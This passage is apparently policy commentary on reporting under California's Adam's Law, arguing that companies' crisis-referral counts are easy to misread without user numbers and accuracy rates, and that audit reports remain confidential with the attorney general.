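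Referral counts will be easy to misread once they are available. A company's count could double because more of its users are in crisis, because it has more users, or because it made its detector more sensitive. The counts would be more useful if companies also reported their number of users and the share of referrals that reviewers judged correct, and more useful still if they reported how many people contacted a helpline.

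The audits under Adam's Law could reveal more, because an auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. But the public may never see those results. According to the legislative digest published by CalMatters (2026), California's attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required an annual public report on the audits from 2028, but the digest of the final version does not mention one.
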